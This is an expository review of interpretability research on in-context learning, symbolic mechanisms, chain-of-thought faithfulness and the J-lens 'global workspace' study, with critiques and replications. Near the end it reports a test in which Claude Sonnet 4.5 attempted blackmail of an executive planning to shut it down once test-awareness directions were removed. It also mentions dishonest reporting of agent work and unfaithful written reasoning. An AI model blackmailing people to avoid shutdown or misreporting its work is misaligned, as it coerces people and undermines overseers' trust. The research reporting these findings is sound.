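*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (2026) argues that the model does not need a map of the graph to continue a random walk. Each word in the walk is a neighbor of the previous word on the graph, so if "bird" once followed "apple", "bird" is a valid continuation the next time "apple" appears. An induction head can predict it by copying the word that followed "apple" earlier.

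Removing attention heads from Llama 3.1 8B supported this account. The full model put about 90 per cent of its probability on valid neighbours. This fell to about 60 per cent without the four strongest induction heads and about 40 per cent without the top 32, but only to about 85 per cent without 32 random heads. The grid was still visible in the activations without the induction heads, but removing the top 32 previous-token heads disrupted it and cut accuracy to about 30 per cent.

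Previous-token heads could produce the grid as a by-product. They add information about the preceding word to each word's vector. The preceding word is always a neighbour on the grid, so over many occurrences a word's average vector becomes a mixture of the word and its neighbours. The paper tested this by starting with random vectors and adding to each one the average of its neighbours' vectors. A single round produced a clear grid.

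Mixing neighbours' vectors makes similarity fall with distance on the map, even though no step computes a distance. Suppose the original vectors have length 1 and are all perpendicular. A corner word has two neighbours, and the word beside it on the edge has three. After mixing, the corner word's vector therefore includes half of the edge word's original vector, and the edge word's vector includes a third of the corner word's. Their dot product is 1/2 + 1/3, or about 0.83. The corner word's dot product is 0.17 or 0.25 with words two steps away, and 0 with words further away.

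The paper acknowledges that this explanation is incomplete. For example, previous-token heads are active from the start, but the grid becomes clear only late in the list. Park and colleagues' experiment moving a word does not settle the matter, because a vector with another word's coordinates may also lead an induction head to copy what followed that other word.

A stronger test of the map is whether a model can use it for something other than continuing the walk. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 13B. The models reliably continued the walk when it was part of their own reply, but struggled when it was in the user's message, where a few formatting tokens separated it from the prediction. Their activations reflected the map equally well in both cases. Induction heads would be expected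 to produce this result, since the current token was no longer a word from the walk when the walk was in the user's message.

Lepori and colleagues then followed the walk with about ten examples of a rule, such as mapping each word to the one two squares below it, and asked about a new word. The open models did poorly, scoring at best about 40 per cent, on the 4-by-4 grid. For a one-step rule, choosing at random among the neighbours seen in the walk would score 33 per cent. When the prompt instead listed each word's coordinates, some models scored above 75 per cent, so they could often learn the rule but not apply it to a map they had only inferred. The researchers call such representations "inert". Models that wrote out their reasoning, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Stronger models have since replaced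 them.

### From tokens to variables and back

Other researchers studied tasks that literal copying cannot solve. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Yang, Campbell and colleagues gave Llama 3 70B two examples of a pattern and an unfinished third. The pattern was either ABA or ABB, and the tokens were random. For example, after "lamp river lamp", "stone cup stone" and "fog nail", the correct completion is "fog". Neither "fog" nor "nail" appears in the first two examples, so an induction head has nothing to copy. The model solved 95 per cent of these problems.

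Yang and colleagues describe three groups of attention heads, which handle this prompt as follows:

| Heads | Layers | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction heads | Early | At the second "lamp", they attend to the first "lamp" and record its place in the example. This marks the token as "A", whatever the word is. |
| Symbolic induction heads | Middle | At the end of the prompt, they attend to the last word of each finished example, find "A" both times, and predict that "A" comes next. |
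| Retrieval heads | Late | They look up which word is "A" in the unfinished example and copy "fog". |

To separate the variable from the word, the researchers paired this prompt with one that contained "river lamp lamp". Both examples end in "lamp", but the word is A in the first and B in the second. If a head's output carries only the word, copying it from the second run into the first should change nothing. If it carries the variable, the model should treat the pattern as ABB and answer "nail". The researchers scored each head by how much copying its output raised the logit of "nail" relative to "fog". A few heads in the early and middle layers had large effects, at the positions the account predicts. A similar test that exchanged the words but kept the pattern identified the retrieval heads.

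Removing the highest-scoring heads of any one group quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero. Removing low-scoring heads from the same layers had the same effect only when almost all of them were removed. The symbolic induction heads were mostly not ordinary induction heads, since the scores for the two roles had a correlation of only 0.13. Symbolic induction scores had a correlation of 0.82 with the scores for function-vector heads, which represent the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate.

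This mechanism comes close to passing all five tests of internal reasoning. The variable "A" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, changing it changes the answer as predicted, it arises in earlier layers, and the same heads handle arbitrary words with no stored association between them. But the inference is very simple, because the variable only has to distinguish two cases. The heads' outputs also retained some information about the particular words, so Yang and colleagues describe the mechanism as approximate.

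In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained models on a similar task to find out when such variables develop. Their transformers also had symbol abstraction heads, but applied the rule differently, by rotating the vector at the final position so that the output became either A or B. Li and Webb measured how often swapping the A and B representations made a model give the other rule's answer.

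Whether a model learned variables depended mainly on the variety of its training data. With 200 training examples, the swap almost never changed the answer, and with 100,000 it always did. Another experiment varied how many tokens appeared in only one role during training. Accuracy on test problems of the same kind stayed near its maximum, but the swap's success rate fell from 98 per cent when no tokens had a fixed role to almost zero when all of them did. Two models can therefore have the same score even though one uses variables and the other uses associations between tokens and roles. Architecture mattered much less. Transformers without some of their usual features learned the variables, and so did plain MLPs, which have no attention.

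### Algebra with letters that change their meaning

The earlier network that added numbers by rotation could store each number's position on a circle in its embedding. *In-Context Algebra*, by Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), sets a harder problem in which letters take on new meanings in every sequence, so a network cannot store those meanings in the letters' embeddings.

The letters stand for elements of finite groups. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into a third, such as addition modulo 3 on the numbers 0, 1 and 2. One element, called the identity, leaves the others unchanged. For addition, this is 0. The model, a transformer with only four layers, reads facts such as "km = m" and has to complete a new one. The researchers trained it on sequences of 200 facts written in 16 letters.

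About 90 per cent of questions at the end of such a sequence can be answered by finding the same fact earlier on. The researchers therefore also tested questions where neither the fact nor its reverse had appeared, and the model still achieved nearly perfect accuracy. They identified three strategies beyond literal copying:

- Commutative copying answers "ab" with the result given for "ba". One attention head did most of both this and literal copying. In groups where order matters, the reversed fact can be wrong, but the head usually promoted its answer anyway.
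- Identity recognition uses two heads. One raises the logits of both letters in the question, and the other lowers the logit of the letter that earlier facts have shown to be the identity.
- Closure-based cancellation collects the letters that belong to the same group and eliminates those that cannot be the answer.

Addition modulo 3 gives a short example of cancellation. Let k, m and r stand for 0, 1 and 2, and suppose the prompt contains "km = m", "mm = r" and "rr = m". The model has to find "mr". Combining m with two different letters can't give the same result, so "mm = r" rules out r. Combining two different letters with r can't give the same result either, so "rr = m" rules out m. That leaves k, which is correct because 1 + 2 is 0 modulo 3. The model could reach this answer without knowing which number any letter stands for.

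Todd and colleagues found separate sets of directions in the last layer's attention output, one for the letters in the group and one for the letters to eliminate. When they swapped the group-membership part between two prompts, the model gave the predicted answer 99.8 per cent of the time. This shows that the information can be separated and controlled. It is weaker evidence that the model's own computation is divided in exactly this way, because they had trained the directions to produce that result.

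The strategies worked almost perfectly on groups of eight elements that the researchers had left out of training. Accuracy was good on semigroups, which need not have an identity or allow cancellation. It was worse on quasigroups, which allow cancellation but need not be associative, and it collapsed on magmas, which need not obey any of these laws. The model had learned several rules that apply to any letters, but it was only about 60 per cent accurate on questions that required it to chain several facts together by associativity.

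### Why written steps allow longer calculations

Transformers have difficulty with steps that depend on one another because each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, at the same position or before it. In a model with 32 layers, a chain of dependent operations can pass through at most 32 layers before the model produces its next-token probabilities. If looking up each link in the chain takes two layers, the model can follow at most 16 links one after another. A longer prompt lets the model work on more positions at once, but does not raise this limit.

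Some calculations can be rearranged to need fewer rounds. A model could follow 16 links in four rounds by working out in parallel where each pair leads, then each group of four, then each group of eight, and then all 16. The limit matters most when a calculation cannot be rearranged this way or the model has not learned to do so.

Each token the model writes enters the first layer at the next position, so one pass can start from the result of another. After n written tokens, the longest possible chain in a 32-layer model is (n + 1) × 32 layers, or 3,232 layers for 100 tokens. Writing tokens is also a way around the late arrival of intermediate concepts that Biran and colleagues found in two-step questions.

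Each generated token passes little information to the next step. A choice among 128,000 tokens carries at most about 17 bits, while the vector that produced it has thousands of entries. Attention also gives later positions access to earlier vectors, but only in layers above the ones that produced them. Some researchers have therefore trained models to skip the token and feed the last layer's vector directly into the first layer as the next input. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (Chang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studies models of this kind.

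### Meanings that develop during written reasoning

Written reasoning might also help by giving a model time to work out what unfamiliar terms mean. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026), Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues examined QwQ-32B, an open model trained by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought. They used BlocksWorld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks by picking up, putting down, stacking and unstacking them one at a time. In the "Mystery" version, the rules stay the same but unrelated words replace the names of actions and relations, so "pick up" might become "attack".

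| Model | Ordinary puzzles solved | Mystery puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 38% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 18% |
| QwQ-32B | 96% | 35% |

QwQ wrote about 3,600 tokens on an ordinary puzzle and 16,000 on a Mystery one. Its accuracy across 15 sets of replacement names ranged from 5 to 47 per cent. It did worst when the new names formed a coherent story, such as "plant" and "harvest", which suggests that the words' usual meanings interfered. When the names were random strings, QwQ identified the puzzle as BlocksWorld and used only about 2,000 tokens, so the researchers left this set out of their analysis.

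They took the average vector for each action at different points in the reasoning and subtracted the average for all actions to isolate what distinguishes each one. As the reasoning went on, the vectors for the same action under different names became more alike. For example, the vector for "attack", which stood for "pick up" in one version, came to resemble the vector for the word that stood for "pick up" in another. The similarity levelled off after about 7,000 tokens, around the time the model usually stopped examining single actions and began combining them into plans.

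QwQ's base model showed much the same change when it read QwQ's text, so the ability to adapt representations in this way existed before reinforcement learning. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning taught QwQ to produce the long text in which the adaptation takes place.

Mixing adapted vectors from late in successful solutions into the early reasoning on other puzzles, while keeping two-thirds of the original vector, increased accuracy. Vectors averaged over all the sets of names worked best, better than vectors from the puzzle's own set, which suggests that the useful part was the action's role and not its name. Gains reached about 10 percentage points for some sets of names but were smaller on average.

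Random vectors also raised accuracy when the researchers added them in early layers, perhaps because they weakened the misleading ordinary meanings. The evidence for adapted meanings therefore comes from layer 20 onwards, where the adapted vectors helped more than random ones. In two further experiments, replacing the model's vectors with averaged ones for the correct actions worked better than replacing them with the same averaged vectors in shuffled order, and subtracting the adapted vectors lowered accuracy by 2.9 points more than subtracting shuffled ones. These effects are small and come from one model and one kind of puzzle, but they are causal evidence that meanings built up during reasoning contribute to the answer.

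### When written steps cause the answer

A model can also write steps that have little to do with its answer. Claude had already answered when it gave its false account of carrying a 1, but steps written before an answer can be unfaithful too. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (Singh, Le and colleagues, 2026) cites studies from 2023 and 2025 that found this.

The serial limit suggests that written steps are most likely to matter when a calculation needs more dependent steps than a single forward pass allows, because some of the work then has to go through the text. If one pass can produce the answer, the text may be redundant. Even when the text is needed, its useful content might differ from what the words appear to say.

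Chang and colleagues tested how much a model's written reasoning influences its answer by replacing it with the reasoning from a different problem. The answer changed 95 per cent of the time, but only 30 per cent of the replacements moved the model towards the other problem's answer, so much of the effect may have been disruption. The experiment shows that the answer depended heavily on the text as a whole, but not that it depended on each step.

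In models that reasoned by feeding back vectors instead of written tokens, swapping the whole sequence of vectors changed 2.5 per cent of answers, and removing it changed 10.7 per cent. Chang and colleagues regard the vectors as faithful, compressed reasoning steps, partly because a simple linear map could recover representations of written steps from them. But about nine in ten answers stayed the same without the vectors, which suggests that most of those answers did not need them.

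Experiments on single steps have given less consistent results. Singh and colleagues used gradients to pick out the steps that seemed most important in the reasoning of two 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, then set those steps' activations to zero. They compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from suppressing other steps at matched positions. In the 70 cases where the effects differed, suppressing the "important" steps did more harm in 33 and less in 37. The method may have chosen the wrong steps, or the models may have repeated their intermediate results elsewhere in the text, so that no single step was essential.

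Lepori and colleagues removed all of the models' written reasoning in the tasks that place words on an invented map. Gemini 2.5 Pro consistently did worse without it, at continuing the walk and at applying a rule to the map. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes did substantially better without it.

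## Intermediate concepts in a common internal format, 2026

A model that answers without writing out its steps has to keep its intermediate results in its activations. By 2025 researchers had located such results on particular prompts, but it was unclear whether different parts of a model represent them in the same way. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) argue that Claude represents many intermediate concepts in a common format, along directions tied to words it could say, and that many later components use those directions.

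The paper compares this format to the "global workspace" proposed in neuroscience, a small pool of information that specialised brain systems share. It takes no position on whether Claude has experiences, and its evidence about reasoning does not depend on the comparison.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer. To find these directions, the researchers calculate how a tiny change in an activation would change the model's final vectors. For a given layer they compute

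J = E[∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)], with t′ ≥ t

- h(t) is the residual-stream vector at that layer and at position t.
- h_final(t′) is the final-layer vector at the same position or a later one.
- The fraction is a Jacobian, which is a table of slopes. Each entry gives the change in one number of the final vector per unit of change in one number of the earlier vector.
- E is an average over both positions and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, taken from text similar to pretraining data.

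To read an activation h, they multiply it by J and apply the model's own last steps, which are normalisation and the unembedding matrix W_U:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(Jh))

This ranks the tokens that the activation would tend, on average, to make the model output now or later. Each row of W_U J is the direction for one token.

Averaging over prompts separates a general tendency from an effect that depends on one context. Suppose one direction raises the logit of "spider" by 1 in each of four contexts, while another raises it by 3 in two and lowers it by 3 in the other two. The second direction can look more important on a single prompt, but its average effect is 0, while the first direction's is 1. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) derives a similar result formally. The average favours directions whose effects are similar across contexts and either grow through the layers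 or persist across positions, though this preference may not be strong near the output.

Including later positions matters because a model often retrieves a fact well before it needs to output it. Neel Nanda, whom Anthropic invited to comment, gives the example of "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026). A model retrieves "basketball" at the token "Jordan", where it is an unlikely next word. Nanda notes that versions of the J-lens restricted to the same position scored only slightly better than the logit lens in Anthropic's tests, so most of the measured gain comes from later positions. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that the largest slopes link a position to itself or involve a few particular positions, and proposes leaving the rest out of the average as noise.

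The logit lens is the special case in which J is the identity matrix, so it assumes that every layer represents concepts the way the last one does. *J-Space* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, compares the two methods on the 34-layer model Gemma 3 4B, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The J-lens ranked "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens listed "spider" only after layer 26.

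Gurnee and colleagues also compared the J-lens with the tuned lens, which learns to predict the model's final output from each layer. On a prompt with the hidden step "Mars" and the answer "red", the tuned lens gave "red" from early on and missed "Mars". The J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token but the best at recovering known intermediate concepts on all six sets of prompts, so it is doing something other than reading off the answer early.

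### What J-space contains

A vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so J-lens directions could together reconstruct almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few at a time. J-space is the set of vectors of the form

c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₖvₖ

where each v is the J-lens direction for a different token, no c is negative, and k is usually at most 25. The J-space component of an activation is the closest such vector to it, and everything else counts as lying outside J-space.

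*J-Space* adds J-lens directions one at a time to a reconstruction of the activations, stopping when the next would improve it less than a random direction would. In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the median number of directions was about 25. With that many, the J-lens directions explained at most 10 per cent of the variance in the activations, beyond what random directions explained. The paper warns against taking this to mean 10 per cent of the model's dimensions or of its information.

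After reading the single word "shark", Claude had "whale", "fish" and "ocean" in J-space, so the figure of 25 does not mean that the model holds 25 separate ideas. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present at any comma across all the middle layers combined, and only one or two in a single layer.

### Swapping the middle step

A list of words shows only what is present in an activation, so the researchers also changed the activation. In a J-lens swap, they exchange the strengths of two directions and leave the rest unchanged. If an activation is 3·spider + 0.5·ant + r, where r is the remainder, the swap produces 0.5·spider + 3·ant + r.

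Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The J-lens listed "spider" in the middle layers, and swapping "spider" for "ant" at every position changed the answer to "6". Across 50 two-step questions, each with a replacement drawn at random from the same category, the answer implied by the replacement became the model's first choice 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These rates are better evidence than the 2025 Dallas example, which came from a selection of successful cases. A failed swap is harder to interpret, because the model may have used a shortcut or the J-lens direction may have matched the concept poorly.

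A swap might succeed only because the "spider" direction overlaps with the direction for "8", so that swapping in "ant" also brings in some "6". In that case, swapping the intermediate concepts should take effect at the same depth as swapping the answers directly. In Sonnet 4.5, the intermediate swap took effect a median of about 17 per cent earlier in the layers, which is good evidence that the model uses the intermediate concept before it has the answer.

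The next experiment asked how much of a concept's effect depends on J-space. For each intermediate concept, such as "China", the researchers averaged activations over prompts that implied it through different clues and asked different questions about it. They subtracted the average for all the concepts, then split the result into its J-space component, which typically held 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, and the rest. They used each part for swaps on 90 questions:

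| What they swapped | Answers that changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| J-lens directions for the words | 60% |
| J-space component of the averaged concept | 61% |
| Everything outside J-space | 28% |
| Everything outside J-space, with the concept's J-space strengths held fixed | 6% |

The last row suggests that most of the 28 per cent also depended on J-space. Changing the other part of the concept apparently led later layers to write the new concept into J-space, and holding J-space fixed prevented this.

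The researchers found a similar result for a planned word in a rhyming couplet. After "The soldier marched into the night," the J-lens listed "fight" at the start of the second line, and Claude wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When the researchers replaced the planned "fight" with "light", the ending became "morning light". The change from "coming" to "morning" shows that the planned word affected an earlier word choice, as "rabbit" had in Claude 3.5 Haiku. This result meets Hanna and Ameisen's strict standard for planning, though only in one couplet.

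Other swaps involved concepts further removed from the output. When Claude was asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", swapping the directions for the English words "big" and "bigger" for those of "long" and "longer" changed its answer from the Chinese word for "big" to the Chinese word for "long". In another pair of prompts, Claude had chosen option A and then learned that the outcome had made it happy in one prompt and sad in the other. At the end of the prompt, the J-lens listed words for repeating the choice in the happy case and for switching in the sad case. Exchanging the directions for these words between the two prompts reversed Claude's choice in both.

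To solve "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7 =", Opus 4.5 has to calculate 21, then 42, then 49. All three numbers at first rose together in the J-lens rankings. They separated about 71 per cent of the way through the layers, when 21 reached first place. 42 followed about eight percentage points of depth later, and 49 reached the top only in the final layers. In activation patching experiments, the same depths mattered for the answer. These results show that the model passes through the intermediate values in sequence, but not whether it computes each one by a general rule or by heuristics like those found in smaller models.

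Claude can also carry out such steps while writing something unrelated. The researchers told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the J-lens listed "nine", then "seven" in later layers, and finally the rest of the word, although neither number helps to predict it.

### One concept in several questions

A common format should let different parts of the model use the same representation. Gurnee and colleagues replaced Claude's internal representation of "France" with that of "China" in prompts that asked about the capital, the main language and the continent, and Claude answered with the facts for China each time. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, also reports that the answer about currency changed to the yuan. It argues that if Claude kept a separate copy of the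 country for each question, the edit would have affected at most one answer.

This worked best for countries. The full test covered 192 swaps across countries, months, animals and numbers, with four kinds of question for each. At normal strength, 76 swaps made the expected answer the model's first choice, including 42 of the 48 for countries and none for numbers. At double strength, 101 did. Excluding countries, 34 of 144 swaps succeeded at normal strength, or about 24 per cent.

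Swaps mostly failed when the original concept was only weakly present along its J-lens direction. The model may handle small numbers outside J-space, or its representation of a number may differ from the direction for that number's token. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, so it supports a shared format for countries much more strongly than for concepts in general.

The model's weights give some independent support. In the middle layers, the next MLP layer responded about ten times as strongly to J-lens directions as to random ones, but it responded about as strongly to the output directions of single neurons as to random ones. Some attention heads also copied J-lens directions between positions with unusual accuracy. When the researchers removed the 1 per cent of heads that did this best, the J-lens lists changed considerably, but the most likely next token changed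 at only 5 per cent of positions, compared with 2 per cent when they removed random heads.

### Tasks that do not need J-space

Much of what a model does may not involve J-space. Gurnee and colleagues showed Claude a passage in Spanish without naming the language, then swapped "Spanish" for "French" while it processed the question. When they asked for the language, the answer became "French". When they asked for a famous author who wrote in it, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But Claude still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked, and still detected a French sentence inserted into it. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens lists for all four tasks, including the two that the swap left unchanged. The pattern held across eight passages.

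The separation was even clearer for line width. Claude can break lines in the right place using the curve-based mechanism found in 2025, and the J-lens listed no numbers while it did so. Swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked Claude for the width of a line, numbers appeared in the J-lens, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from "F", for "forty-six", to "S".

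To test J-space as a whole, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every position, except those for words the model was about to output. When they did this across the most layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification, grammar judgements and extracting answers from a text barely changed. Ordinary text stayed fluent, although some predictions no longer fit the context, such as the topic of a medical paper.

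The ablation harmed Claude's performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, much less when Claude wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. The researchers suggest that the text held intermediate results that J-space would otherwise have held. This fits the view that written steps help a model get around a limit on computation within the forward pass.

The two kinds of task are harder to separate than the examples suggest. Performance on multiple-choice factual questions held up, but performance on open trivia questions, translation and summarising fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues call the tasks that hold up "automatic" and those that suffer "flexible". They acknowledge that they cannot predict which group an arbitrary task belongs to, so for now the distinction describes the results more than it explains them.

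### What pretraining and later training contribute

The researchers also found J-space in a base model, which has had no post-training, so next-token prediction is enough to produce it. They do not know how early in pretraining it appears.

Post-training changed what J-space contained. In one prompt, a user mentioned taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and said that the pain had gone. At the word "is" in the user's statement about the pain, the J-lens listed "unsafe" and "dangerous" in the post-trained model but "pain" and "now" in the base model. The post-trained model's J-space already contained an assessment of the message, while the base model's represented its subject.

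Another experiment changed J-space through training. The researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to explain relevant ethical principles whenever someone interrupted a task to ask for a reflection, then tested it without interruptions. On tasks where an agent had invented a software bug, the model's average dishonesty score when reporting on the work fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing J-lens directions for words such as "ethical" and "honestly" raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but had no effect on the original model. Nanda considers this weak evidence for J-space in particular, because researchers could also have arrived at the technique from other theories of how models work.

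Experiments are harder to interpret when the model writes a long response. In a test scenario, Sonnet 4.5 discovered compromising information about an executive who planned to shut it down. It attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but in 13 after the researchers removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional". They think silently recognising the test had helped to prevent blackmail. Nanda points out that the intervention also makes the model less likely to write that the scenario is a test, which would itself change the rest of the response. The swaps on two-step questions avoid this problem because they measure only the next token.

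### Nanda's review and the test on Qwen

Nanda accepts the central claim that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results, and had expected something like it. Large models can solve short multi-step problems in one forward pass, so the result of an early step must be in the residual stream when a later layer needs it. If many circuits produce a concept and many others use it, representing it with a consistent direction is efficient, much as programmers give separate parts of a program a common interface. A concept that only one circuit produces and only one other uses would not need a shared direction.

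This reasoning does not specifically favour the J-lens, which Nanda regards as a rough approximation to the working memory. For example, many tokenisers split "22" into two digits, but a model could still have a single direction for twenty-two. Nanda also expects errors to matter more in interventions than in reading, because a swap or ablation also acts on the inaccurate part of a direction.

The review examines one alternative explanation of the two-step results in detail. Suppose the directions for France and Paris have a common part, which Nanda calls "Frenchness":

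France ≈ Frenchness + country

Paris ≈ Frenchness + capital city

Given "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a model could activate Frenchness from "champagne" and "capital city" from the question at the same time, then add them to get Paris. Swapping France for China would still change the answer to Beijing, even though the model had never used "France" as a step towards "Paris". If this explanation were right, swapping France and swapping Paris should work about equally well. Nanda rejects it for Claude because swapping the intermediate concept was much more effective than swapping the answer in the layers between them. The explanation also fits countries and their capitals better than spiders and the number 8.

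Nanda found the poem, the choice between repeating and switching, and the ordered arithmetic especially convincing. In the review, Nanda was more cautious about some of the paper's detailed claims about J-space, which may have other explanations or may not hold for other models.

With Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, Nanda then tried to reproduce the results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using 25 prompts to calculate the J-lens:

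| Test | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Concepts shared across languages | Replicated for both reading and intervention |
| Recognising misspelled words | Replicated |
| Associations | Poor scores, which Nanda still counts as a success because the test accepted only one word |
| Two-step facts | Swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the middle step |
| Poetry | Did not replicate |
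| Arithmetic | Did not replicate |

Nanda says experimental error or Qwen's weaker abilities could plausibly explain the failures on poetry and arithmetic. The result on two-step facts is harder to dismiss, because it is closer to what the Frenchness explanation predicts. Nanda suspects the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and relied on pairs such as France and Paris. This explanation is plausible but was made after the fact, and even if it is right, the replication does not support the paper's most important claim about reasoning. A better test would use questions whose answers have no such simple relation to the middle step.

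The team also found that the J-lens listed certain Chinese phrases after ambiguous text, such as crossword clues and isolated lines of poetry, a result not in the original paper. Qwen has single tokens for these phrases, one of which means "what does it mean". They appeared much less often when extra text made the meaning clear, and steering against them made Qwen worse at recognising puns and continuing rhymes. The tokens might represent an operation the model is about to perform, that of working out what kind of text it is reading. Nanda treats the finding as preliminary, because the tokens could just indicate confusion and the steering could have damaged the model in general.

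### Is the result built into the method?

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel objects, in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall* (2026), that the J-lens measures reportability by construction. The Jacobian measures how an internal change affects the output, so the directions it finds would be expected to affect the output. Hoel adds that reportable information would naturally also be used in reasoning and generalisation. The logit lens, an even more direct measure of what the model is ready to output, recovers much of the same structure.

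Hoel mainly objects to the use of these results in arguments about consciousness. The objection has force against the tests of verbal report, because when the researchers swap "soccer" for "rugby" and Claude names rugby, the method has mostly done what they designed it to do. It has much less force against the spider experiment, because the definition of the "ant" direction does not require it to produce "6". The Spanish passage is also informative, since the same swap changed one answer without affecting another task. Hoel grants that reportability may be useful for multi-step reasoning.

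The objection also concerns how Gurnee and colleagues divide Sonnet 4.5 into early layers with little J-space content, middle layers that hold the workspace, and late layers that prepare the next token. They admit they drew the late boundary partly after seeing the results. Hoel argues that without this boundary, little distinguishes the workspace from what the model is about to output, and cites an outside analysis in which open models lacked the three sharp blocks seen in Sonnet 4.5. Nanda's team also found less distinct blocks in Qwen. The swaps don't require sharp boundaries, so this part of the objection weakens the claim about a distinct workspace more than the claim that intermediate concepts affect answers.

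### Concepts that are not single tokens

The J-lens has directions only for single tokens, so it lists "blackmail" as "black" and the reader must infer the rest. It also does not show how the model relates tokens that appear together, such as "spider", "legs" and "eight".

Gurnee and colleagues tried to remove the first limit with a method they call a template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write passages that stopped just before the word would appear, and averaged the activations at the end of those passages. They then adjusted the average to pick out what distinguishes that word from the others. In one test, Claude gave "Russian" as the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* and *The Nutcracker*. Swapping the template-lens direction for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the answer to "German", but swapping the J-lens directions for the first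 token of each name did not.

On a larger set of questions, the J-lens did much worse when the intermediate concept had more tokens, while the template lens did about equally well at every length. Some failures of the J-lens therefore come from its vocabulary and do not show that the model skipped a step. The template lens sometimes gives the final answer too early, as the tuned lens does.

### Later replications

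*JLence*, an independent project run on a laptop, tested four models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. When the models were asked for the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower, the J-lens ranked "Paris" highly in much earlier layers than the logit lens did. In Gemma 2 9B, "France" and "Paris" were near the top in the same layers, so the ranking alone does not show which came first. Swapping France for China also changed the answers for capital, language, continent and currency.

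As a control, the project applied the same swap to a question about Germany. The swap did not affect the answer in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, but in Gemma 2 9B it changed the answer from Berlin to Beijing. Gemma's direction for France apparently also represented something common to European countries, so the successful swaps in that model are weaker evidence for a specific intermediate concept.

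The selective effects did not replicate. Swapping Spanish for French changed the answer about a passage's language, but it also turned the passage's continuation into French. In Gemma 2 9B, removing J-space directions lowered performance on multi-step reasoning by 35.6 per cent, compared with 31.8 per cent for random directions. The project attributes the difference from Claude to model size and to how it chose directions. For the Gemma ablation it used a fixed set of 40, whereas Gurnee and colleagues chose the active ones at each position. The failure therefore does not show that small models lack selective effects.

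*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) provides stronger support for the swaps. On Qwen3.6-27B, swapping the intermediate concept produced the implied answer in 47 of 90 two-step questions (52 per cent). In the test of reuse, 80 of 192 swaps succeeded, close to the 76 in Claude. Removing the direction for the concept in the question left 26 of 36 correct answers intact, while removing an unrelated word's direction left all 36 intact. These results show that the directions matter in an open model, but the success rate does not resolve Nanda's worry, which depends on whether swapping the answer works even better.

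Wang and Reid also argue that the J-lens cannot detect a concept that the model holds without using it for the next token. They say this is why they found few remembered words in Qwen and could not make it call a concept to mind. The argument seems too strong as stated. J is an average over many contexts and later positions, so a direction can have a large average effect even when it has none at the current token. In Claude, the J-lens did list numbers that were irrelevant to the sentence being copied. The poor results in Qwen may come from the model, the way they calculated the lens, or both.

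*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) extends the method to models that process images. The 40 test questions each began with a picture of a national flag and led through an intermediate concept to the answer. Changing the directions for the first concept could redirect the final answer, and changing those for the intermediate concept as well gave better control.

Wang and Reid mainly studied looped transformers, but one of their examples concerns shortcuts. They asked which currency the boot-shaped country used before 2002. The intermediate concept is Italy and the answer is the lira, but "currency" and "2002" together suggest the euro. Ouro-2.6B, which runs its 48 layers four times, answered correctly. The lens found "euro" in 259 places in the second loop and 188 in the last, while the count for "Italy" rose with each loop and reached 390. Huginn-0125, which repeats a much smaller block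 of layers, answered "euro", and the lens found Italy-related words in only five places. The counts are correlational, and the two models differ in training as well as design, but the results are consistent with a model needing the intermediate concept to overcome a misleading association.
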